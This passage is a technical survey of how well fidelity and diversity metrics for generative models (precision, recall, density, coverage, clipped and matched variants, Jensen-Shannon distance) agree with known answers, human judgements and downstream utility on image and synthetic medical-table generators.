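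A test on a trained model, DiT-XL-2, is more persuasive. Guidance should make images more typical and less varied, but with uncorrected distances it raised Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83. With corrected distances, guidance lowered Clipped Coverage from 0.79 to 0.55 and still raised Clipped Density, from 0.86 to 1.15. The increase in coverage under uncorrected distances therefore seems to be an effect of hubs. The corrected Clipped Density also matched people's ability to tell generated images from real ones at least as well as the uncorrected version did, with the clearest gains in DINOv3 features.

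The correction often made that agreement worse for precision, density and P-precision. The researchers suspect that outliers among the real samples are the cause, because Clipped Density also got worse when they stopped shrinking its large balls. Rescaling therefore doesn't reliably improve existing scores, and ordinary precision is better computed from the original distances.

### Sets of unequal size

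The expected coverage of a perfect model depends on the sizes of both sets. For M generated and N real samples, both large, the formula of Naeem and colleagues gives about 1 − (1 + M/N)^(−k), so M/N has the same effect as the density ratio r. With 5,000 generated images, 50,000 real ones and k = 5, a perfect model gets a coverage of only about 0.38. Using many more generated samples than real ones hides failures, because the extra samples compensate for bad ones. A model whose output is 90% noise gets 0.97 when there are ten generated samples for every real one, the same as a perfect model with sets of equal size.

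Expected precision and density don't depend on M, the number of generated samples, because they are averages over those samples and their balls depend only on the real set. Recall uses balls around the generated samples. These balls grow as M shrinks, so a small M can inflate an imperfect model's recall. Coverage is more sensitive to the ratio of the set sizes than precision, recall or density. Noise in the bin counts also gives the Jensen-Shannon distance a floor that depends on both set sizes.

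### Matching samples one to one

*CADMA* avoids rewarding a few generated samples for lying in many real samples' balls. It links a real sample to a generated one whenever the generated sample lies in the real sample's ball, then finds the largest set of links in which no sample appears twice. It computes its scores from three counts: C, the number of real samples with at least one link; G, the number of generated samples with at least one link; and T, the number of pairs in that largest set.

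matched coverage = T/N,

mode-dropping score = (C − T)/N,

mode-collapse score = (G − T)/N.

With enough links, the model that splits its samples 90/10 between two equally common modes can match all the real samples in the first mode but only a fifth of those in the second. Its matched coverage is then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the other two scores are both 0.4. Ordinary coverage with the same large k would be close to 1.

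One test of this started with seven equal clusters and moved samples from six of them into the seventh, so that the correct coverage fell in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. The average error was 0.019 for matched coverage, 0.025 for Clipped Coverage, 0.204 for ordinary coverage and 0.206 for recall. On CIFAR-10 classes, the errors were 0.039, 0.051, 0.239 and 0.252, in the same order. Matched coverage is only slightly more accurate than Clipped Coverage, and its main advantage is that it also shows which samples lack partners. For 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from StyleGAN-XL, it showed that the model made too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no roosters or old-fashioned aircraft.

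The mode-dropping score covers only real samples that the model still reaches, so it falls again when a rare mode disappears completely. The lost mode lowers matched coverage instead.

Both diagnostic scores also require sets of equal size. With 5,000 generated and 50,000 real samples, at most 5,000 pairs are possible, so matched coverage can't exceed 0.1 and a perfect model appears to drop modes. The matching also needs a larger k, because with few links many samples go unmatched even when both sets come from the same distribution. The results were stable for k between 40 and 80, and *CADMA* uses 70. Matching adds about 1% to the running time.

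### Digits and speech in ImageNet features

All of this assumes that distances in the feature space are meaningful. Naeem and colleagues doubted that a network trained on ImageNet provides meaningful distances for data unlike photographs. They compared the usual 4,096 VGG-16 features with 64 features from an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. The samples were handwritten digits from DCGAN and spoken digits from WaveGAN, a GAN for sound. They converted the spoken digits into spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time.

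| Score | ImageNet network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Density, handwritten digits | 0.047 | 0.491 |
| Recall, speech | 0.029 | 0.572 |
| Coverage, speech | 0.020 | 0.653 |

Recall was about 20 times higher and coverage about 33 times higher with the random network. A perfect model has the same expected coverage in any feature space, but this no longer holds when the real and generated distributions differ. At k = 5 and with sets of equal size, a coverage of 0.020 corresponds to a uniform density ratio of 0.004, and a coverage of 0.653 corresponds to a ratio of 0.24.

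Naeem and colleagues prefer the random features because the handwritten digits look good and the speech samples, though of poor quality, include many different digits. That is a sensible argument against a coverage of 0.020, but it doesn't show that 0.653 is right, since a network that overlooks differences would also give high scores. The comparison also changes both the training and the number of dimensions.

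Some evidence supports random features. On StyleGAN faces, all four scores responded to truncation much as they did with ImageNet features. But random features don't solve the problems of high dimension. When Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed repeated their scaling and contrast tests with the 64 random features, precision and recall were as lopsided as before.

Before scoring any model on unfamiliar data, an evaluator can test a feature network by damaging real samples in known ways and checking that the scores fall. Thompson and colleagues did this for graphs. Scores from different feature networks should never be ranked together.

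### Training the same model 25 times

Even with the features, k and set sizes fixed, a score depends on chance. *The FID Lottery* separates the effect of chance in training from its effect in sampling for SiT, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The researchers trained one SiT design 25 times on ImageNet, each time with a different random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. They drew ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained network and computed FID, precision, recall, density and coverage for all 250 sets.

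The table shows the standard deviation between networks, after averaging each network's ten sets, and the standard deviation between sets from one network. The last column combines these to give twice the standard deviation of the difference in score between two networks, when each is trained and scored once. A smaller difference could easily be luck.

| Score | Mean | Between networks | Between draws | Gap that luck can explain |
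|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 1.3 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 0.012 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 0.012 |
| Density | 0.442 | 0.0053 | 0.0037 | 0.018 |
| Coverage | 0.224 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 0.006 |

Retraining the network changes FID about three times as much as drawing new images from the same network does. The two effects are nearly equal for precision, density and coverage. Published error bars usually come from redrawing images from one network, so they leave out most of the uncertainty in FID and at least half of the variance in the other three scores.

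Recall, by contrast, shows no sign of distinguishing these 25 networks. If they all had the same true recall, redrawing alone would make their ten-set averages differ by about 0.0044/√10 = 0.0014, and the observed figure is 0.0012. The balls used to compute recall move with each redraw, and the resulting noise hides any differences that exist.

The study also used these scores for its other questions, and precision, density and coverage mostly behaved like FID. For all four, the random noise that SiT's training adds at every step caused the most variation between networks, followed by the starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers also trained four sizes of SiT for 2 million steps and compared the ranking of the seeds during training with their final ranking. For FID and density, the rank correlation approached 0.8 by about 1.4 million steps on most sizes. For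 recall, it stayed below 0.6 at every earlier snapshot and was sometimes negative early in training, so choosing a run early by its recall is close to choosing at random.

These figures come from one family of generators, measured in Inception features, so the margins in the table are only a guide for other models. The margins are also small compared with the effect of guidance. When the researchers tuned guidance to give the lowest FID, precision rose from 0.485 to 0.843, density from 0.442 to 1.320 and coverage from 0.224 to 0.295, while recall fell from 0.314 to 0.135. The three scores that use balls around real samples also rise, and recall falls, when a generated sphere shrinks inside the real one. Guidance may have made the images more realistic, but part of the change could come from samples moving towards the centre of the feature space.

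## Checks against known answers and human judgement

Researchers can test a score on artificial data for which they know the right answer, or compare it with human judgements of the samples. Räisä and colleagues did large-scale tests on artificial data, turning failures reported in earlier papers and several new ones into a suite of pass-or-fail checks.

### Pass marks set in advance

The suite covers six pairs of measures: precision and recall, their symmetric and probabilistic versions, density and coverage, α-precision and β-recall, and a pair that counts a ball as covered only if it contains several samples. Räisä and colleagues left out precision-recall curves because they wanted single numbers. They also left out Kim and colleagues' smoothed scores because one comparison of 1,000 points in two dimensions hadn't finished after half an hour.

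Many of the checks compare 1,000 real samples with 1,000 generated ones in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and a score must pass in all three. A program averages ten repeats and applies fixed criteria. In one check, two normal distributions are moved past each other, and the score must be at least 0.2 higher where they coincide than at either end, where they barely overlap. A score that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and falls back to 0.3 would pass. Thirteen stricter checks require the score to be within 0.05 of a known value, usually 0 or 1.

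Fourteen of the milder checks test whether a score behaves as intended. Precision and density each pass 8 of them, and recall and coverage each pass 5, but on different data:

| Artificial setting | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted normal distribution | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, plus a heavy-tailed column | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Modes disappear one at a time | pass | pass | pass | pass |
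| Shifted normal distribution with one outlier | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Modes fade together | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Narrower or wider normal distribution | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Modes missing, then invented | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Two modes merged into one | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Solid ball inside a separate ring | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Five other settings | fail | fail | fail | fail |

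Density probably fails only narrowly when modes fade together. The generated samples all stay inside the real data, so a fidelity score should remain constant, and the program allows it to vary by at most 0.05. When Salvy and colleagues reran the suite, density's result on the stricter version of this check changed from pass to fail. Seven results changed in all because the suite doesn't fix its random seeds, but the four totals out of 14 stayed the same. Clipped Density passed 9 of these checks and Clipped Coverage passed 7.

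### High and low diversity

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the generated data have the same centre but a standard deviation of 1,000. The generated data cover the whole range of the real data, which suggests high diversity. But only two or three of 1,000 generated samples fall within three real-data standard deviations of the centre, which suggests the model hardly reproduces the real data.

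Räisä and colleagues accept both answers. They call a diversity measure "high" if it stays up in such a case and "low" if it falls, but require it to behave the same way in every variation of the check. Recall passes as a high measure and β-recall as a low one. Coverage fails, probably because it falls in one dimension when the generated distribution is too narrow but can stay near 1 in 64 dimensions, as in Park and Kim's example.

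The merged-modes check comes from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*. The real data form two normal clusters with centres a distance μ apart, and the model generates a single wide cluster. The paper reports that neither precision and recall nor density and coverage respond to the difference, but in the suite, precision and density pass the check.

Fidelity scores may pass this test for the wrong reason. In one dimension, the real data have a variance of 1 + μ²/4, but the generated data have a variance of 1 + μ². At μ = 5 the standard deviations are about 2.7 and 5.1, so roughly a quarter of the generated samples lie outside the range of the real data. These samples can lower a fidelity score even if it is insensitive to the empty space between the clusters. Generated data with a variance of 1 + μ²/4 would test more directly whether a score detects merged modes.

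### Four settings that defeated every measure

All twelve measures failed the mild checks in four settings. In one, the real and generated data differ by six standard deviations in a single column, and up to 1,000 other columns match. The scores should stay near 0, but the matching columns hide the difference. The squared distance between two samples averages about 2 per column, or 2,002 for 1,001 columns, and the shift adds 36. That distance varies by chance from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 89, so the shift barely affects which samples are nearest neighbours. Räisä and colleagues found that only α-precision and β-recall came close to passing, and suspect that the neural network trained on the real data picks out the column that differs.

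Two other settings use cubes with sides of length 1 that share a fifth of their volume, so fidelity and diversity should both be 0.2. One setting varies the size of both sample sets, and the other varies only the size of the generated set. In 64 dimensions, shifting one cube by just 0.025 along each axis reduces the overlap to a fifth. This moves the cube a total distance of 0.2, while two random points inside it are about 3.3 apart. Scores that use distances between samples therefore treat the two cubes as almost the same. That is an error if the goal is to measure shared support. But if distance represents visible difference, a score of 0.2 would be far too low, because every generated sample would look almost like a possible real one.

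The last setting compares a continuous column with the same column rounded to whole numbers. If real ages are whole numbers and a model generates ages such as 41.37, none of its records is fully realistic. Most measures failed only when the rounding was very fine compared with the spread of the data, so that rounded values lay closer to the originals than neighbouring samples did. A one-line check for whole numbers would find this error, so requiring a general measure to detect it seems unnecessary.

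### Why a score can't settle whether one model is good

A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a model is good enough to use, not just whether it beats its rivals. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can be trusted for such absolute judgements. Precision passed 2 of the 13 strict checks, density 8, recall 4 and coverage 7. In Salvy and colleagues' rerun, precision passed 3, density 7, recall 2 and coverage 7.

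Precision and recall often fail because even a perfect match scores well below 1. Density can be far too high, reaching about 200 in two high-dimensional checks where identical distributions scored about 1. An α-precision of 0.5 was the best attainable score in 64 dimensions but a sign of bad data in lower dimensions. Coverage has an advantage because Räisä and colleagues choose k so that a perfect model's expected coverage exceeds 0.95, which is also the pass mark. That pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and Clipped Coverage failed two strict checks because identical distributions scored just below it, at 0.947 and 0.941.

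Many scores were also still changing with sample size at around 10,000 samples, so a choice such as dropping rows with missing values can change a score even if the model stays the same. Räisä and colleagues advise evaluators to test how much such choices matter. They recommend precision, P-precision and P-recall for finding mode problems, and advise against precision, recall and symmetric precision when outliers matter. If several measures remain suitable, they suggest computing all of them to see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

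### How much toy data can prove

Räisä and colleagues defend testing on simple data, such as two normal distributions, on the grounds that such data isolate one failure at a time and the right answer is known. They add that a measure that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data such as photographs or medical records.

The reply is convincing for some failures but not all. A network that extracts image features may never produce 1,000 independent columns of which only one is wrong, so failing that check is weak evidence about how a score handles photographs. But in tables, a single wrong column is an ordinary error. The results on outliers and spheres have better support, because other researchers found the same problems in real images. RESFLOW's density depended heavily on a few odd CIFAR-10 photographs, and Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed raised precision by reducing the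 contrast of face images.

Some of the checks may also be irrelevant or badly designed. Räisä and colleagues answer that many would have to be removed before any measure passed nearly all the rest. Among the 14 milder checks, this is truer of the diversity measures than of the fidelity measures. Without the four checks that every measure failed, precision and density would each pass 8 of 10, while recall and coverage would each still pass only 5. Precision also fails many of the strict checks, but those matter less to someone who only wants to rank models.

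Räisä and colleagues agree that an imperfect measure can be useful, and they don't want reviewers to reject every new one that fails a check. They worry that a real dataset may contain several of these problems at once, and that one alone can make a score uninformative. Whether it does depends on whether the problem affects all the models equally. The ranking stays the same if the gaps between balls lower every model's precision by about 0.25, but not if an outlier's ball happens to contain half of one model's samples and none of another's.

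### The Jensen-Shannon distance outside the suite

The suite doesn't include the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures neither fidelity nor diversity alone. No test with known answers seems to cover all three families. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports the Jensen-Shannon divergence for synthetic tables alongside precision, recall and their probabilistic versions, but the right scores for such tables are unknown.

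We can calculate how the divergence would perform in the settings where the other measures failed. When one column out of 1,001 differs by six standard deviations, the divergence for that column is about 0.99 bits, close to the maximum. The average over all columns is 0.001 bits, less than the roughly 0.003 bits that chance alone gives with ten bins per column and 1,000 samples in each set. An evaluator would therefore find the error by looking at each column separately but miss it by reading only the average.

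For the two cubes, the true divergence is 0.8 bits in any number of dimensions, because a fifth of each distribution overlaps exactly and the rest doesn't overlap at all. In 64 dimensions, each column alone gives at most 0.025 bits, and a grid over all 64 columns would have far too many cells to fill. For the rounded column, the divergence depends on the bins. If each bin is one unit wide and centred on a whole number, the divergence is 0. If the bins are half a unit wide and centred on whole numbers and the points halfway between them, the rounded values fall only in the bins centred on whole numbers. The continuous values are split about evenly between the two kinds of bin, so the divergence is about 0.31 bits.

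### A thousand people sorting images

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared scores with human judgement for 41 image generators. Thirteen were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on faces and eight on bedrooms. The 1,036 paid participants gave about 207,000 answers. At least 25 people judged each generator, and nobody judged more than one.

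Each participant saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. They knew that half of the images were real. After 40 practice images they judged 100 real and 100 generated ones, with no time limit, and learned the right answer each time. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

The result is the human error rate, the share of all 200 images that people put in the wrong group. A rate of 50% means they were guessing. The rate includes real images that people took for fakes, a mistake that also becomes more common as a model improves. For RESFLOW, people misjudged 9% of the real images and 9% of the generated ones. For LSGM-ODE, one of the two most convincing CIFAR-10 models, they misjudged 42% and 46%.

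If people mistook unusual real images for fakes, their error rate would partly measure how typical an image is. Stein and colleagues found no such tendency on ImageNet or faces, but a weak one on CIFAR-10 and bedrooms. They attributed it to poor or computer-rendered pictures in the real data. On bedrooms, it disappeared when they removed the 6% of real images that people most often called fake.

Diffusion models were the most convincing on every dataset except faces, where they were about level with GANs, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score computed from Inception features correlated strongly with human error. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 features instead, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* still cites the study for this advice in 2026.

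### Diversity scores track realism better than fidelity scores

Stein and colleagues plot their correlations without printing the numbers. Their published error rates and DINOv2 scores give these Pearson correlations, where 1 means that the score rises in a straight line with the human error rate:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.14 |
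| Density | −0.86 | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.35 |

With eight to thirteen models per dataset, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.5. Still, it is surprising that coverage correlates better with human judgements than precision or density does on all four datasets, since people judged only realism.

This is possible because bad images also lower coverage. Stein and colleagues likewise conclude that recall and coverage measure more than diversity, and that precision measures more than fidelity.

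The negative correlations on CIFAR-10 come from five models whose images people easily recognized as fake. RESFLOW, the least convincing of the thirteen models, has the highest precision, 0.87, close to the 0.88 of real test images. Without those five models, the correlation of precision with human error rises from −0.70 to 0.85, and that of density from −0.86 to 0.74. Both scores are useful for comparing fairly good CIFAR-10 models, but they can rank a very bad model first.

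Recall's correlation of 0.35 with human judgement on ImageNet is not a fault, because recall is meant to measure diversity. Stein and colleagues sampled DiT-XL-2 with weak and strong guidance. Strong guidance raised the human error rate from 29% to 33%, but it made the images within each class much more alike. They measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different images in a set. For 100 images per class, the score averaged 15.9 for real images, 14.2 with weak guidance and 5.6 with strong guidance. Recall correctly fell, from 0.84 to 0.60, but coverage rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95.

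### ACGAN against StyleGAN2-ada

The rule for merging scores can matter a lot, as it does for two of the CIFAR-10 models: ACGAN, an early GAN that uses class labels, and StyleGAN2-ada, a later version of StyleGAN for small datasets.

| | ACGAN | StyleGAN2-ada |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate, all images | 15% | 39% |
| Generated images taken for real | 12% | 40% |
| Density | 2.06 | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 0.07 | 0.52 |
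| Sum of density and coverage | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Harmonic mean of density and coverage | 0.14 | 0.60 |

ACGAN scores much higher than StyleGAN2-ada on the sum of density and coverage, although people rarely took its images for real and its samples reach only 7% of the real neighbourhoods. StyleGAN2-ada scores higher on the harmonic mean. ACGAN's lead on the sum comes more from density than from adding the two scores. If we cap density at 1, the sums become 1.07 for ACGAN and 1.22 for StyleGAN2-ada. StyleGAN2-ada also has the higher sum of precision and recall, at 1.22 compared with 0.85.

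The same holds across all thirteen CIFAR-10 models. The sum of density and coverage has a correlation of −0.54 with human error, which rises to 0.73 when density is capped at 1. The harmonic mean has a correlation of 0.98. The choice between sum and harmonic mean hardly matters for precision and recall, where the correlations are 0.90 and 0.92.

These figures favour the harmonic mean when density has no cap, but they don't show that it gives diversity the right weight, because people saw single images and couldn't judge diversity. Coverage alone has a correlation of 0.97, and the harmonic mean follows coverage closely when density is much larger.

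### The clipped versions, and the failure on faces

In 2025, Salvy and colleagues compared their clipped scores with the same human error rates. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage both had correlations above 0.8 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. Ordinary density's correlations on these datasets range from −0.86 to 0.58, so clipping improves it by a large margin. Ordinary coverage already exceeds 0.8 on all three, so clipping brings no clear improvement there, and the case for Clipped Coverage has to rest on the artificial tests.

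On faces, neither clipped score correlated significantly with human error. Efficient-vdVAE, a variational autoencoder, has the highest Clipped Density of any face model, 0.42, but the lowest human error rate, with people misjudging only 9% of the images in its trials. InsGen, a GAN, has a Clipped Density of 0.12 and an error rate of 26%. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.06 between Clipped Density and human error. Leaving out Efficient-vdVAE raises it only to 0.31, so that model alone doesn't explain the weak correlation.

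The features may be the cause. The Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features also failed to match human judgement on faces, though it matched on the other three datasets. People are very sensitive to small flaws in a face, and DINOv2 may not represent those flaws well. If so, no score based on counting neighbours in that feature space could detect them.

Salvy and colleagues designed their scores for absolute judgements, which Räisä and colleagues advise against. PFGM++, a diffusion model, has a Clipped Density of 0.39 on CIFAR-10, which is meant to be equivalent to 39% good samples and 61% bad ones. Salvy and colleagues take such values as evidence that models can still improve a lot. Yet in trials with PFGM++ images, people misjudged 44% of the images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If 61% of the model's images had been noise, people would have recognised most of the fakes at a glance.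 The score may reflect differences that people can't see in images of 32 by 32 pixels, but it can't be read as the share of images that look real.

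## When the measures put trained models in a different order

Few people could tell a synthetic patient record from a real one, so developers who generate medical tables depend on scores. *SurvivalGAN* (Norcliffe, Cebere and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from all three families for the same six generators. Its datasets describe patients at the start of a study and record the time until an event such as death, or until the patient left the study. The scores below cover only the columns that describe the patients.

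### Six generators of heart-failure patients

PHEART is the largest of their datasets with a full set of scores. It holds 40,409 heart-failure patients from 30 medical studies, in 29 columns. SurvivalGAN is a GAN with extra components for event times. CTGAN is a GAN for tables in general, and ADS-GAN is one that avoids copying real patients too closely. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, NFlows is a normalizing flow, and PrivBayes models each column from a few others and adds noise for privacy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

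| Generator | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurvivalGAN | 0.958 ± 0.02 | 0.689 ± 0.06 | 0.902 ± 0.05 | 0.546 ± 0.01 | 0.013 ± 0.01 |
| PrivBayes | 0.811 ± 0.01 | 0.975 ± 0.01 | 0.557 ± 0.02 | 0.685 ± 0.01 | 0.008 ± 0.01 |
| ADS-GAN | 0.941 ± 0.04 | 0.489 ± 0.08 | 0.889 ± 0.10 | 0.493 ± 0.05 | 0.039 ± 0.02 |
| CTGAN | 0.929 ± 0.03 | 0.931 ± 0.02 | 0.823 ± 0.08 | 0.874 ± 0.02 | 0.015 ± 0.01 |
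| TVAE | 0.987 ± 0.01 | 0.665 ± 0.01 | 1.264 ± 0.02 | 0.638 ± 0.03 | 0.017 ± 0.01 |
| NFlows | 0.582 ± 0.02 | 0.991 ± 0.01 | 0.292 ± 0.01 | 0.261 ± 0.04 | 0.044 ± 0.01 |

Merging the pairs gives the following scores, with ranks in brackets:

| Generator | Precision + recall | Their harmonic mean | Density + coverage | Their harmonic mean | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 1.860 (1) | 0.930 (1) | 1.697 (2) | 0.848 (1=) | 0.015 (3) |
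| PrivBayes | 1.786 (2) | 0.885 (2) | 1.242 (5) | 0.614 (5) | 0.008 (1) |
| TVAE | 1.652 (3) | 0.795 (4) | 1.902 (1) | 0.848 (1=) | 0.017 (4) |
| SurvivalGAN | 1.647 (4) | 0.802 (3) | 1.448 (3) | 0.680 (3) | 0.013 (2) |
| NFlows | 1.573 (5) | 0.733 (5) | 0.553 (6) | 0.276 (6) | 0.044 (6) |
| ADS-GAN | 1.430 (6) | 0.644 (6) | 1.382 (4) | 0.634 (4) | 0.039 (5) |

Five of the 15 pairs of the six generators change order between the two sums. Some of these changes could be luck. If the errors in the individual scores are independent, we can combine their standard deviations to estimate how much the gap between two generators varies from run to run. In three of the five pairs, the gap is more than twice that spread under both sums, so the choice of measures decides which generator scores higher. These pairs are PrivBayes and TVAE, PrivBayes and SurvivalGAN, and CTGAN and TVAE.

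### Scattered rows raise recall

NFlows has the best recall of the six, 0.991, and the worst coverage, 0.261. Its precision is 0.582, so about four in ten of its rows lie outside every ball around a real patient. The large balls around these rows raise recall but not coverage.

The rows that land among the real patients are also unevenly spread. Norcliffe and colleagues don't state k, but if it was 5, a density of 0.292 spread evenly over the real patients would give a coverage of about 0.72. The measured coverage is far lower, so these rows must fall mostly in the balls of a minority of patients.

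PrivBayes has a milder form of the same problem. Density divided by precision measures how deep inside the data a generator's realistic rows lie. The ratio is 0.69 for PrivBayes, so a row inside at least one real ball lies in 0.69k balls on average. It is 0.89 for CTGAN and 0.50 for NFlows. Many PrivBayes rows therefore count as realistic but sit at the sparse edges of the data, which lowers density but not precision. PrivBayes also has a recall of 0.975 but a coverage of only 0.685. Replacing precision and recall with density and coverage therefore lowers the sum of the two scores by 0.54 for PrivBayes and 0.16 for CTGAN.

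The fall from second place is much larger than the noise, but the rank afterwards is uncertain. ADS-GAN leads PrivBayes by 0.14 on the sum of density and coverage, and that difference varies by about 0.11 from run to run. On the harmonic mean the lead is 0.02, which is too small to rank one above the other.

METABRIC, a breast cancer dataset with 689 columns and only 1,093 patients, takes the conflict to an extreme. Norcliffe and colleagues report these scores for five of the generators:

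| Generator | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-GAN | 0.001 | 0.982 | 0.002 |
| NFlows | 0.004 | 0.950 | 0.006 |
| CTGAN | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.011 |
| TVAE | 0.014 | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| SurvivalGAN | 0.009 | 0.698 | 0.034 |

Recall and coverage are both meant to measure diversity, but they rank the generators in almost exactly opposite orders. The combination of near-zero precision and high recall arises when a generated sphere lies just outside the real one in many dimensions. On such data, a recall of 0.98 is almost no evidence that the generator reproduces the patients.

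### Right columns, wrong rows

PrivBayes has the best Jensen-Shannon distance on PHEART, 0.008, even though almost a fifth of its rows lie outside the real data. This is probably because the distance compares one column at a time. The paper doesn't describe the bins, but 0.008 is too low for a histogram over all 29 columns together. With 40,409 rows on each side, two samples from the same distribution would be about 0.008 apart with only eleven bins. The joint histogram would need at least 2²⁹ cells, more than 500 million, so even a perfect generator would get a distance far above 0.008.

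If so, PrivBayes matches each column about as well as a second sample of real patients would, and its errors are in how it combines the columns, which a column-by-column distance can't detect.

The measures also disagree about NFlows on METABRIC, where it has the best Jensen-Shannon distance, 0.007, but a precision of 0.004. Its columns are distributed much like the real ones, but almost none of its rows fall near a real patient. The low precision doesn't prove that the individual records are implausible, because small errors in many of the 689 columns can add up to a large distance between rows.

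The order of the best four generators by Jensen-Shannon distance on PHEART is also weak evidence. Their distances range from 0.008 to 0.017, each with a reported standard deviation of 0.01. The paper rounds these deviations to two decimals, which is too coarse for differences this small. Only the gap between those four and the last two, ADS-GAN and NFlows, seems reliable, and it is less certain for ADS-GAN.

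### Reversals that come from the merging rule

TVAE and SurvivalGAN swap places depending on how we combine precision and recall. TVAE leads on the sum, 1.652 to 1.647, and SurvivalGAN leads on the harmonic mean, 0.802 to 0.795. TVAE's precision and recall are further apart, which lowers its harmonic mean more. But SurvivalGAN's recall has a standard deviation of 0.06, and a change of that size would move its sum by 0.06 and its harmonic mean by about 0.04. The leads are only 0.005 and 0.007, so the two models are tied on both measures.

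TVAE and CTGAN are a more serious case. TVAE leads by 0.2 on the sum of density and coverage, more than twice the spread between runs, but the two tie at 0.848 on the harmonic mean. TVAE's whole lead comes from its density of 1.264. *LaTable* (van Breugel, Crabbé and colleagues, 2024) interprets a density above 1 for TVAE on other tables as a sign that the model has collapsed onto a dense region of the data. TVAE's recall of 0.665 and coverage of 0.638 on PHEART are consistent with that interpretation. If we cap density at 1, CTGAN leads on both the sum (1.70 against 1.64) and the harmonic mean (0.85 against 0.78).

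On AIDS, a clinical trial dataset with 1,151 patients, TVAE has the lowest sum of precision and recall of the six generators (1.682) but the highest sum of density and coverage (2.004). It also has the worst Jensen-Shannon distance (0.054), though two other generators are within 0.006 of it. If density is capped, SurvivalGAN has a higher sum of density and coverage than TVAE on this dataset too.

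### Which order predicts a useful table?

Norcliffe and colleagues also trained models on each synthetic table to predict survival, then tested them on real patients. They report the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5. On PHEART, the C-index was 0.668 for training on real patients, 0.638 for SurvivalGAN's table, 0.621 for TVAE's, 0.612 for CTGAN's, and between 0.557 and 0.566 for the other three.

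The three generators with the best C-index also have the three highest sums of density and coverage. PrivBayes has the lowest C-index, although it ranks first on Jensen-Shannon distance and second on precision and recall. These results favour density and coverage, since a model can learn to predict survival from synthetic rows only if they preserve the links between columns.

This test is imperfect because the C-index also depends on the event times, which SurvivalGAN produces with a dedicated component and which none of the scores in the table covers. The result also changes with the downstream measure. NFlows does better than TVAE on the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities.

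### More tables, with the same conflicts

LaTable is a diffusion model trained on many different tables at once. Van Breugel and colleagues compared it with four generators trained separately on each table, including ARF, which uses decision trees. They averaged the scores over 78 datasets and also scored real data:

| Generator | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
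| LaTable | 0.866 | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| ARF | 0.836 | 0.942 | 0.700 | 0.832 |
| TVAE | 0.812 | 0.877 | 0.739 | 0.805 |
| CTGAN | 0.720 | 0.912 | 0.584 | 0.741 |
| TabDDPM | 0.469 | 0.823 | 0.414 | 0.535 |

ARF narrowly leads on the sum of precision and recall, 1.778 to 1.766, but LaTable leads clearly on the sum of density and coverage, 1.765 to 1.532. Part of the reason is that ARF's recall is almost the same as that of real data, so a better generator could hardly score higher on recall. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that recall was high for every method, even those that failed on other measures. Models trained on LaTable's output also predicted real labels better than those trained on ARF's.

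Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TABGEN-ICL*, reported precision, recall and Jensen-Shannon divergence together for 13 generators, averaged over five datasets. They printed the first two as errors, which the table below turns back into scores. It adds their average error in the distributions of single columns:

| Generator | Precision | Recall | Divergence | Rank on divergence | Single-column error |
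|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabSyn | 0.962 | 0.977 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.4% |
| TabMT | 0.661 | 0.496 | 0.0063 | 4= | 4.5% |
| GReaT | 0.985 | 0.899 | 0.0106 | 11 | 15.5% |
| STaSy | 0.889 | 0.973 | 0.0134 | 13 | 12.4% |

GReaT, a language model fine-tuned to write each row as text, has the best precision of the 13 generators but is eleventh on divergence. It writes believable rows but gets the proportions wrong. TabMT is last on both precision and recall, yet its columns are more accurate than those of every other generator except TabSyn, and it ties for fourth on divergence. STaSy, a diffusion model, reaches nearly all of the real rows but is last on divergence. Across all 13 generators, precision plus recall has a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with divergence.

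With GPT-4o-mini, the paper's own method, TabGen-ICL, improves on an earlier method in recall but not in Jensen-Shannon divergence. TabGen-ICL asks the language model for new rows and supplies real rows as examples, taken from parts of the data that the output so far underrepresents, whereas the earlier method picks its examples at random. Recall improved greatly, with the share of missed real rows falling from 8.1% to 4.7%. The divergence worsened slightly, from 0.0078 to 0.0080, even though TabGen-ICL uses it in every other round to choose examples.

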